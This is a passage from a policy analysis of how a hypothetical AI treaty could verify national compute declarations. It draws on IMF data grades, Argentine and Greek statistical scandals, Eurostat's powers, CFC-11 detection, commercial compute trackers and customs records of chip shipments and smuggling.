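In late 2025 the IMF's annual review gave India a C for its national accounts, the statistics that include GDP. India published the figures often and on time, and had subscribed to the SDDS since 1996. But the figures still used 2011/12 as their base year, the year that supplies the assumptions about what an economy produces and consumes. IMF staff also criticised how India adjusted for price changes, and found that GDP measured by production sometimes differed quite a lot from GDP measured by spending. They still used India's official figures throughout their report.

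In *New GDP series to spur IMF rating upgrade*, Bhardwaj (2025) reported that this was India's second C in a row and expected a better grade once India published new figures. The Indian government also said the new series would address the IMF's concerns, according to Surabhi (2025) in *GDP base revision to take care of IMF concerns and ‘C’ grade*. India moved its base year to 2022/23 in February 2026. The C may have added some pressure, but BOFIT's *Macroeconomic data overhaul reveals little change in Indian economy’s general performance* (2026) calls the update long-awaited, so India might well have made it anyway.

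The new series lowered nominal GDP by 3 to 4 per cent in each of the last four fiscal years, mainly because statisticians had reassessed the size of the informal economy, according to the World Bank's *India Development Update* (2026). The C grade had indicated weak methods, but not the size or direction of the error. That may not matter much for economic advice, but it does for thresholds, including those between the World Bank's income classes, which rely on national accounts like these. A state that declared 1,030,000 H100-equivalents and then revised its total down by 4 per cent would have about 989,000 and drop a tier.

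### Argentina's inflation and growth figures

Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index in early 2007. Official inflation soon fell well below what provincial statistical offices and private economists measured. For 2012 the government reported about 11 per cent, while private estimates averaged about 25. The government had a financial motive to report low inflation, since it then paid less on its inflation-linked bonds. In 2011 it fined several consultancies that published higher estimates.

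Economists outside the government doubted the growth figures too. In 2012 the IMF's Board set Argentina a series of deadlines for better price and growth data. On 1 February 2013, six years after the government's intervention, it censured Argentina, the first country to receive this sanction. Being barred from borrowing from the IMF was not much of a threat, because Argentina had repaid its loans in 2006 and was not asking for new ones.

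In early 2014 Argentina's government introduced a new price index and new GDP figures, but the IMF was not satisfied. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the price index and published a replacement in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November. Three years of censure seem to have achieved less than the change of government did.

The growth figures were also used in an automatic trigger. Argentina had issued securities that paid investors extra when, among other conditions, annual growth exceeded a set rate, which for 2013 was 3.22 per cent. Growth that year was about 5 per cent on the old base year but 3.0 per cent in the new series, and Argentina did not pay. In 2023 a London judge ruled that Argentina had applied the formula wrongly after the change of base year and owed investors about €1.3 billion.

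The IMF had wanted better GDP data, so the revision was not suspicious in itself. But a better method can move a figure across a legal threshold just as a false one can. If a treaty lets states improve how they count chips, it should also specify how to recalculate the threshold.

### The Greek deficit and Eurostat's powers

EU law limits a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. A state that exceeds this limit can face the excessive deficit procedure, which may lead to binding demands for budget cuts and, in the euro area, fines. Each state reports its own deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, twice a year.

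These are the figures for Greece's 2009 deficit:

| Date | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (plan) | 3.7 |
| October 2009 (estimate) | 12.5 |
| April 2010 | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 15.4 |

Part of the increase was an ordinary forecasting error, since 3.7 per cent was a plan and the recession cut tax revenue. But forecasting error does not explain why Greece also raised its deficit figure for 2008, a year that was already over, from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent within three weeks in October 2009. In January 2010 the European Commission blamed poor methods, political pressure on statisticians and deliberate misreporting.

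Eurostat had publicly stated reservations about Greek figures several times since 2004, when an earlier revision showed that Greece had broken the 3 per cent limit in the years around its entry into the euro. The Commission then asked for stronger powers to check national accounts, but in 2005 governments agreed only to a weaker version. Eurostat could visit statistical offices and question their methods, but it had little access to the ministry and agency accounts used to compile the totals.

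After the second Greek revision, governments gave way. Eurostat now has three main powers over deficit figures:

- **Auditing.** A 2010 regulation lets Eurostat examine the accounts of central, regional and local government bodies when it finds significant risks or problems with a state's data.
- **Stating a reservation.** If Eurostat doubts a figure, it can publish it with a warning and an explanation.
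- **Amending.** If there is evidence that a figure breaks the accounting rules, Eurostat can publish a corrected one and justify the change. It had this power before the crisis, but better access to accounts made it more useful.

Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine euro-area states up to 0.2 per cent of GDP if they misreport debt or deficit data deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had left health spending out of its accounts, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because Salzburg had misreported its debts.

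Eurostat is a closer precedent for certification than the IMF. Eurostat can replace a state's figure with its own, while the Commission and the member governments decide the consequences. An AI treaty could divide these roles in the same way. But Eurostat relies on binding EU law, courts that can enforce it and members who would lose a great deal by leaving. The United States and China would probably not give an outside body the same power over their chip counts.

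Eurostat's acceptance of his data did not protect the statistician who corrected the Greek figures from prosecution. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over Greece's statistical office in August 2010 and reported the deficit figure of 15.4 per cent that November. Eurostat accepted it without reservation. Greek prosecutors charged him in 2013 with inflating the deficit and harming the state. Judges dismissed the charge more than once, but other judges revived it, and the case did not end until 2019.

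In 2018 Greece's supreme court upheld Georgiou's separate conviction for breach of duty and his two-year suspended sentence. He had been convicted for not putting the figure to a vote of the office's board. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of the office solely responsible for such decisions. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial in that case.

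An official who corrects a country's chip count from 980,000 to 1,040,000 could face similar anger, since the correction would bring in inspectors and heavier duties. A treaty can require that this official serve a fixed term and send the figure to the treaty body without approval from a minister or board. The treaty would still depend on national courts to respect those rules.

### A data standard for computing

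A computing standard could use the same parts as the IMF's system. The duty to supply data would apply to every party, and a false figure would be a breach just like a missing one. A publication standard would then set coverage, frequency and deadlines. The values here are only illustrative:

| Data | Coverage | Frequency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips, by model | sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents | quarterly | 30 days |
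| Idle, stored and broken chips | the same sites | quarterly | 30 days |
| Chips imported, exported and scrapped | all AI chips | monthly | 30 days |
| Computing rented abroad, by country | contracts above 1,000 H100-equivalents | quarterly | 60 days |

States could report site-level figures confidentially and publish only national totals and metadata. A small state might report once a year, much as the IMF's e-GDDS has lighter requirements than its SDDS. The stricter reporting standard should be compulsory for states near a reclassification threshold, because those with the most to hide would not volunteer for it.

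Reviewers would then assess how the state produces its count. They would look for the problems described earlier, such as unreported military sites and chips counted twice, and ask who can change the total before the state submits it. They could also trace a sample of entries back to purchase invoices and electricity bills.

The final part would be a grade. If the grade had no effect on the official figure, a state with poor statistics could stay just under the line for years. A treaty could instead add a margin to a declaration when the method behind it is weak. With invented margins, a declaration of 940,000 H100-equivalents would become:

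| Grade | Margin | Official figure | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 940,000 | middle |
| B | 3% | 968,000 | middle |
| C | 8% | 1,015,000 | top |
| D | inspectors count the chips | their count | depends on the count |

The state would have a reason to improve its records, because better records could return it to the middle tier. The margins need not be a punishment if they reflect the usual error of such methods, but measuring that error would take several years of corrections.

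However, governments would then fight over the grades. The IMF acknowledges in its guide that its older grades tended to be too favourable, with more than 85 per cent of country teams rating the data adequate or broadly adequate. Evaluators attributed this partly to staff worrying about their relations with governments, even though the grades had almost no consequences. Reviewers would face far more pressure if a C grade led to inspections, so the treaty should set most of the grade by formula and require reviewers to publish their reasons for any override.

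### Chips missing from the records

Reviewers who work from records can find errors that leave a trace in them, such as imported chips missing from the register. But if a ministry bought the chips through a front company and housed them in an unregistered building, the records could show no discrepancy. The statistical office might not know about the building either, and reviewers could give its honest, careful count an A even though it omitted those chips.

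Economic statistics are harder to falsify in this way because many outsiders have evidence to check them against, whereas few can see into an unlisted data centre. Anyone in Buenos Aires could compare the official inflation rate with shop prices, and provincial offices kept publishing their own indices. Unpaid suppliers to Greek hospitals knew how much they were owed.

A review of methods would therefore suit states well below a threshold. It would also help inspectors elsewhere, who could use a poor grade for scrapped chips, for example, to decide which records to check against the racks. It could not replace a physical count for a state at 980,000.

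## Reliance on commercial and academic compute trackers

Compute trackers do not depend on official records, so they can find a data centre that is missing from those records. But their estimates are rough, and roughest for China, whose declaration other governments would most want to check.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data centre hub, researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or older databases. They then check satellite images for the large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits also help, because diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, and the application often lists how many there are and how large.

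Cooling is a good clue to size because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The estimate has two steps:

computing power in megawatts = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computing power in megawatts ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document stated. The same model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the Microsoft data centre used a different type of cooling.

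The second step depends on the chips inside, which a satellite can't see. Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. By its method, 100 megawatts could power about 69,000 H100s, or enough B200s in 72-chip racks to equal about 121,000 H100s. At the ratio of compute to power it estimates for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, 100 megawatts would support the equivalent of only 48,000 H100s.

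Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows that site from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers date one building's opening to June 2025 because an image shows coloured streaks over its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. For another building, they also noted the cars parked outside. They estimate that the site had 170 megawatts of computing power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August 2026. The estimate assumes that the racks are about 76 per cent full, the reported rate for the whole development zone. The number of H100-equivalents would be about 107,000 if the racks were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

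### Coverage and error

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems, mostly from company announcements and existing lists. They searched the web in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. Epoch AI now maintains the data as its list of GPU clusters. Its newer data centre hub covers fewer, larger sites in more detail.

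Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data relies instead on chipmakers' revenue, disclosures and analysts' estimates. It covers six chip designers and gives a world total, but sales alone don't show which country a chip ended up in.

| Dataset | What it counts | Share of world capacity | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | AI supercomputers | 10–20% | true national totals probably 5–10 times higher |
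| Epoch AI, data centres, December 2026 | large sites, building by building | 46% (90% range: 30–79%) | power within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |
| Epoch AI, chip sales, 2026 | flagship chips of six designers | no single figure | about 15% below Nvidia's own count for its Blackwell chips |

None of these trackers could safely be used to decide a tier near the threshold. Pilz and colleagues found 110,000 H100-equivalents in China. Multiplying that by five gives 550,000 and by ten gives 1.1 million, so with the threshold at one million, their data would allow either tier.

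Errors at individual sites partly cancel out when the estimates are added up. If a state had ten equal sites and the errors in Epoch AI's power estimates were independent, the estimated total would be within about 11 per cent of the true figure in four cases out of five. For a central estimate of 980,000 H100-equivalents, that means roughly 870,000 to 1.09 million. But a wrong assumption about which chips a country uses would skew the estimate for every site in the same direction, and the calculation leaves out sites that nobody has found.

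Changes in coverage can also look like growth. Pilz and colleagues compared the Chinese capacity in their dataset with estimates from the market research firm IDC. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, IDC's total grew by 74 per cent and theirs by about 250 per cent. Much of the difference arose because their coverage doubled from 10 to 20 per cent of IDC's total. If a treaty relied on such a dataset, a state could move up a tier because researchers had become better at finding its data centres.

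Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, among them Zoe Hawkins, Boxi Wu and Vili Lehdonvirta, record which AI chips customers can rent in the regions where large cloud companies operate. They found such chips in only about thirty countries. Anyone can repeat this survey, which shows where the chips are, which company runs them and who designed them. It does not show how many there are, and it leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use. It might help confirm that a state belongs in the lowest tier, but it could not place a state near the top tier.

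Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* would be of little help to a treaty that attributed chips to their users, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

Outsiders also know little about the hardware behind individual training runs. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although news reports had widely linked others, including DeepSeek, to the chips.

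### When trackers disagree

Analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output show how far trackers can differ. Epoch AI collected the chip counts in this table. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents using the average weights implied by Epoch AI's own totals, about 0.35 H100s for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Source | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
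| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types | | 70,000–150,000 |

Bernstein's chip count is only 13 per cent below SemiAnalysis's, but its estimate of computing capacity is almost 30 per cent lower because it assumes fewer of the faster chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely in China. According to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei depended in 2024 and 2025 on a stock of dies (the silicon at the heart of a chip) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced. Even an accurate count could be useless for measuring China's capacity if it excludes chips containing those dies.

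Epoch AI's estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figure falls outside this range. Epoch AI sensibly put more trust in SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, but this makes the agreement between the two trackers weak confirmation. A treaty body that wants several independent estimates would have to trace each one back to its evidence.

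Trackers also disagree about individual sites in the United States, where information is much better. Epoch AI compared six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The two trackers may have different evidence about construction or define capacity differently.

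That disagreement is hard to settle from outside because SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to companies and does not publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. A state that lost a tier dispute would want to see the calculation. Epoch AI publishes much of its own, but states can learn from it what to hide. For example, its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. A government that wanted a lower estimate could encourage its companies to build that way.

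### China and the Top500 list

Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips. Some give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, or count server racks instead of chips. Pilz and colleagues' dataset included only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries but described the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates. They left China out of their chart of planned expansion because there was too little information.

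Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because operators of smuggled chips have strong reasons not to disclose them. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's later estimate was somewhat higher, though the two ranges overlap.

China used to be much more open about its supercomputers. The Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest, relies on voluntary submissions. In late 2019, more than 220 of the 500 machines listed were Chinese. By June 2026, only 30 were Chinese, while 162 were American, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

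The decline followed US sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres and suppliers. Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting its leading systems. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* says around 2021, Pilz and colleagues say 2022, and The Express Tribune (2026) says 2023. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers entered for a computing prize.

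China returned to the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a Shenzhen machine that entered in first place. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflop/s on the list's main test, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine has no dedicated AI accelerators and came fourth in a test closer to AI work. The Express Tribune reported one expert's view that China wanted recognition for its chip design. If so, China resumed disclosure for the prestige, after stopping when disclosure brought sanctions. A list of this kind would have shown China's capacity shrinking while it was growing fast.

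American companies also leave machines off the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not be among the top five if the big cloud companies submitted theirs. The test takes up computer time that the companies could sell, and competitors could learn from the result what the companies own. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), although companies were building AI data centres very quickly that year.

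### How outsiders found the CFC-11 emissions

The best argument for using trackers comes from the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam until the treaty phased it out, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

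A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with computer models of the wind, to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because large parts of the world had no suitable stations.

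The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions were back at about their 2008–2012 level. The scientists' published measurements were enough to prompt inspections, even though nobody had given the scientists authority over China's data.

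The Chinese estimate had an error of more than 40 per cent, but this did not matter because reported production was close to zero. Trackers could be just as useful for detecting that a state has 1.2 million H100-equivalents when it declares 300,000. They would be little help in the dispute over whether a state has 980,000 or 1,040,000, because that 6 per cent gap is smaller than their error.

Chips are also harder to detect than CFC-11. The gas spread across borders to stations that China did not control, whereas only someone who knows where to look can see a data centre's heat and power lines. Even for CFC-11, scientists took about five years to publish the first finding.

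### Credit ratings as a legal trigger

Financial regulators have already given private estimates legal force. In 1936 US regulators restricted banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began basing brokers' capital requirements partly on ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators followed. A downgrade could then force an investor to sell a bond or hold more capital, much as a tracker's estimate could move a state into a higher tier.

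The rules guaranteed demand for the agencies' ratings, because many investors needed a rating whether or not they believed it. By then bond issuers usually paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

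Congress responded with Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which required federal agencies to review their rules, remove references to credit ratings and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still removing such references in 2023, so a tracker's name may be difficult to remove once it is written into a treaty.

The same act made rating agencies more liable for ratings quoted in the legal documents for new bonds, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, and that part of the market stalled until the SEC suspended the requirement. A tracker might withdraw in the same way if a state could sue it over a tier decision, which would leave the treaty with no figure. Protection from lawsuits would prevent this, but it would also remove one reason for the tracker to be careful.

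The analogy with credit ratings is limited because a rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, which can take years to prove wrong, while a chip count describes something that exists now. Inspectors could therefore test a tracker's figures each year against the sites they visit. Today's trackers also differ from rating agencies in that they are not paid by the states they measure, though a treaty could give those states a reason to start paying them.

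### Money, continuity and the effect of legal weight

Epoch AI is a non-profit that relies heavily on grants, and it also does paid work for AI companies. OpenAI paid it to develop a set of mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, after publishing the work, and later said it should have been more open. This is not evidence of bias in its chip counts, but a tracker with legal influence would need to publish its contracts in advance. Commercial trackers have other conflicts of interest. Their clients may own shares in the chipmakers whose output the trackers estimate, and IDC publishes its figures on Chinese AI computing together with Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

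The trackers' nationality may matter as much as money. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and CNAS are all American, and China is unlikely to let American organisations decide its tier. Many of the best satellite images also come from American companies. The US government can restrict their sales, and in March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to one commercial image service. A treaty could use the median of estimates from trackers in several countries, so that one biased tracker could not decide the result. This works only if the trackers have separate sources.

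A tracker also may not exist in ten years. Government-backed networks had measured CFC-11 for decades before the unexpected emissions began, whereas Epoch AI dates only from 2022. Its data also have gaps that would be unacceptable in a legal register. In February 2026, for instance, it left Amazon's newest chip out of its sales model because it had too little information. A treaty could pay trackers through multi-year grants from a common fund, so that no single government could cut off their funding.

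Giving these trackers legal weight could also lead companies and governments to withhold the evidence they rely on. Companies announce large data centres to impress customers and investors, and local officials publish permits because little depends on whether foreigners read them. Epoch AI used a local government notice to estimate when another building at Horinger would open. If such notices could lead to inspections, Beijing would probably tell officials to stop publishing them, much as Chinese institutions stopped submitting to the Top500. Governments may also punish the people who make the estimates, as Argentina did when it fined economists for publishing inflation figures higher than the official ones.

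For these reasons, it is safer to use a tracker's estimate to trigger an investigation than to use it as the certified figure. The trigger would need a wider margin than the 5 per cent gap suggested earlier for a secretariat, because a tracker's estimate could easily differ from an honest state's total by more than that.

Evidence about named sites is stronger than a national estimate because it supports a minimum that holds even if trackers have missed other sites. Suppose a state declares 700,000 H100-equivalents and trackers document sites that together hold about 1.4 million. Even if every site estimate were 1.4 times too high, the true total would still be about one million. The state could then fairly be asked to explain those sites or open them to inspectors. But a low estimate should never move a state down a tier, because trackers may have missed some of its compute.

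## Checking declarations against chip shipments and customs records

A chip leaves a paper trail long before anyone can photograph the building it ends up in. Its maker invoices it, a server company mounts it in a machine, and customs officers log the machine at one border or several. A certifier could add up these records for a whole country and compare the result with the state's declaration, using a simple ledger:

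expected stock = past stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Inspectors check a site's records in much the same way, but they start with a physical count. A certifier that has only shipment data must work out the stock from years of sales and trade records, then guess how many of the chips still work.

### A ledger for State A

State A has grown since the earlier examples and now declares 980,000 H100-equivalents, just under the line of one million. It had no AI chips six years ago. The certifier finds these shipments, all invented, in H100-equivalents:

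| Year | Production | Imports | Exports | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 290,000 | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 360,000 | 40,000 | 360,000 |

The additions come to 1,080,000. Operators seldom report when they scrap a chip, so the certifier has to assume a lifetime. If each year's chips start work at the end of that year and all last equally long, the stock at the end of year 6 is:

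| Assumed lifetime | Chips already retired | Expected stock | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | none | 1,080,000 | top |
| 5 years | year 1 | 1,040,000 | top |
| 4 years | years 1 and 2 | 980,000 | middle |
| 3 years | years 1 to 3 | 860,000 | middle |

State A and the certifier could therefore agree on every shipment and still disagree about the tier, because one assumes four years and the other five. The same could happen if they both assumed a steady failure rate but chose different rates. If 5 per cent of the surviving chips fail each year, State A has about 1,008,000 H100-equivalents left; at 6 per cent, it has about 995,000.

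Fast growth hides some of this problem, since most of State A's chips are too new to have worn out. If it had added the same total in equal steps of 180,000 a year, a lifetime of four years instead of five would cut the expected stock by 20 per cent rather than 6. The ledger will therefore get less reliable as growth slows.

The MIRI draft counts a chip until its destruction is certified, which would remove the need to guess. But this rule works only for chips that were registered from the start.

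### Chipmakers' sales figures

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, but their published accounts don't reliably show where the chips are. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore because it invoiced customers there, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent. On revenue of about $130 billion, the difference is more than $20 billion. That would buy about 670,000 H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, although Nvidia also sells other products. A ledger based on billing addresses would nearly put Singapore in the top tier because of chips that never went there.

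Accounts that sort sales by the customer's headquarters would list chips in a Malaysian data centre under the United States if an American company bought them. This works for a treaty that counts chips by owner, but not for one that counts them by location.

Governments may not have better figures of their own. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks with the authorities. A treaty could require chipmakers to report every delivery by model, quantity and address.

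### Customs codes and assembly hubs

Customs records show where goods went, but not exactly what they were. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its servers under the international code 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30. The codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade data, warns readers not to treat such figures as a count of AI chips.

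Assembly can also distort the count. A country might import 100,000 accelerators under the customs code for computer parts, build them into servers and export 98,000 of them under a different code. If the certifier tracks only the code for parts, the country appears to have 100,000 accelerators when it has 2,000.

One way to test customs data is to compare the exporter's record of a trade with the importer's, a method known as mirror statistics. Juniewicz did this for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

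If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chip type. This range is based on two cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which lists alleged smuggling cases with their values and chip types. A billion dollars bought about 40,000 H100-equivalents in a case that involved only H100s, and about 65,000 in one where most of the chips were newer B200s.

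Some of the gap between export and import records may involve goods other than AI servers, and some may have causes other than smuggling. The records can differ because importers often list the country where goods were made, while exporters list where they are sending them, and because import values usually include freight and insurance. Juniewicz claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, which seems right.

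China's customs office recorded these imports even though the exports may have broken American rules. It had little reason to leave them out, since selling restricted American chips is legal inside China. A tiered treaty would give it a reason, because every recorded import would raise China's total.

The ledger would also treat the transit country unfairly, because Malaysia's expected stock would include up to 210,000 H100-equivalents that had already left. This might be useful, since a hub that risked moving up a tier would want to document every chip that leaves. Malaysia currently documents departures better than arrivals, as it has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025 but requires no licence to import them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

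Seizures add little to the totals. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs intercepted 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026. At the prices above, the servers amount to perhaps 500 to 800 H100-equivalents.

### Chips that never cross a border

Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. For China, this gap was modest in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, while roughly one million Nvidia chips arrived legally, according to Epoch AI. The 910Bs had about as much computing power as 70,000 H100s. Excluding the Commerce Department's narrower figure, estimates of Huawei's 2025 output run from 390,000 to 550,000 chips, so the part of China's supply missing from customs data has grown quickly.

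For these chips, the certifier would need factory production records, and the state whose tier is in question controls access to them. Imported components can also distort the count. Huawei built many of its chips around dies from Taiwan. A ledger of only finished imports would omit those dies, and one that lists both the dies and Huawei's production would count the same chips twice.

### Estimates of chips smuggled into China

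CNAS, Epoch AI and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, have each estimated how much computing power smugglers brought into China. Epoch AI compares the three estimates in H100-equivalents. The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| Zakaria | uses CNAS's estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
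| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model. Some of the underlying evidence is also weak. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

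Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It added up alleged diversions from the supply chain, corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, and got about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated sales on China's grey market, which gave about 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of it, and had to base its central guess of 25 per cent partly on research on tax evasion.

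Later figures are harder to compare. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 276,000 chips to China in 2026, or 4 per cent of planned American production, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts but did not disclose a chip count. Tom's Hardware divided the 1.5 gigawatts by each chip's rated power and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, which would be 3.4 million or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.5 gigawatts also has to power the rest of the servers and the network, Epoch AI's ratios for data centres give 1.0 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

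These estimates allow a rough calculation of China's total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged smuggling cases, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025, so legal supply was about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million, with a central estimate near 1.9 million. China's official total for that date, 1.61 million, falls inside this range, though the comparison is approximate because the official total uses 16-bit speed and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The official total would fit the central estimate if China had retired about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or if the official count had missed that many.

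The ledger contains no evidence that China's published figure is false, but it would not have revealed an error of several hundred thousand. Such an error would hardly matter if the top-tier threshold were one million, because legal supply alone puts China above that, but at two million China's tier would depend on the estimate of smuggling.

Even complete import records would leave out chips that a country rents remotely, because those chips stay abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

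### How existing treaties match shipments

The ozone Secretariat has compared exporters' and importers' reports for years. According to UNEP, exporters named the destination of 99.0 per cent, by weight, of the chemicals they shipped in 2024. Importers, for whom naming the source is voluntary, did so for only 72.0 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 2012.

The Secretariat passes the data on so that governments can look for discrepancies themselves. In May 2026 it sent export summaries to all 161 parties that exporters had named as destinations. It sends import data to an exporting country only if that country asks. It wrote to all 71 countries that importers had named as sources, and 25 asked for the figures.

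In principle, every exported tonne should also be recorded as an import. UNEP's world totals for 2024 are 642,927 tonnes of exports and 607,251 tonnes of imports, a gap of almost 6 per cent. In 2021 the gap was 17 per cent, and in 2018 imports exceeded exports by a third. Shipments still at sea at year-end may explain some of this, but the 2024 gap is as large as the one between State A's two counts, even though the system has had decades to improve.

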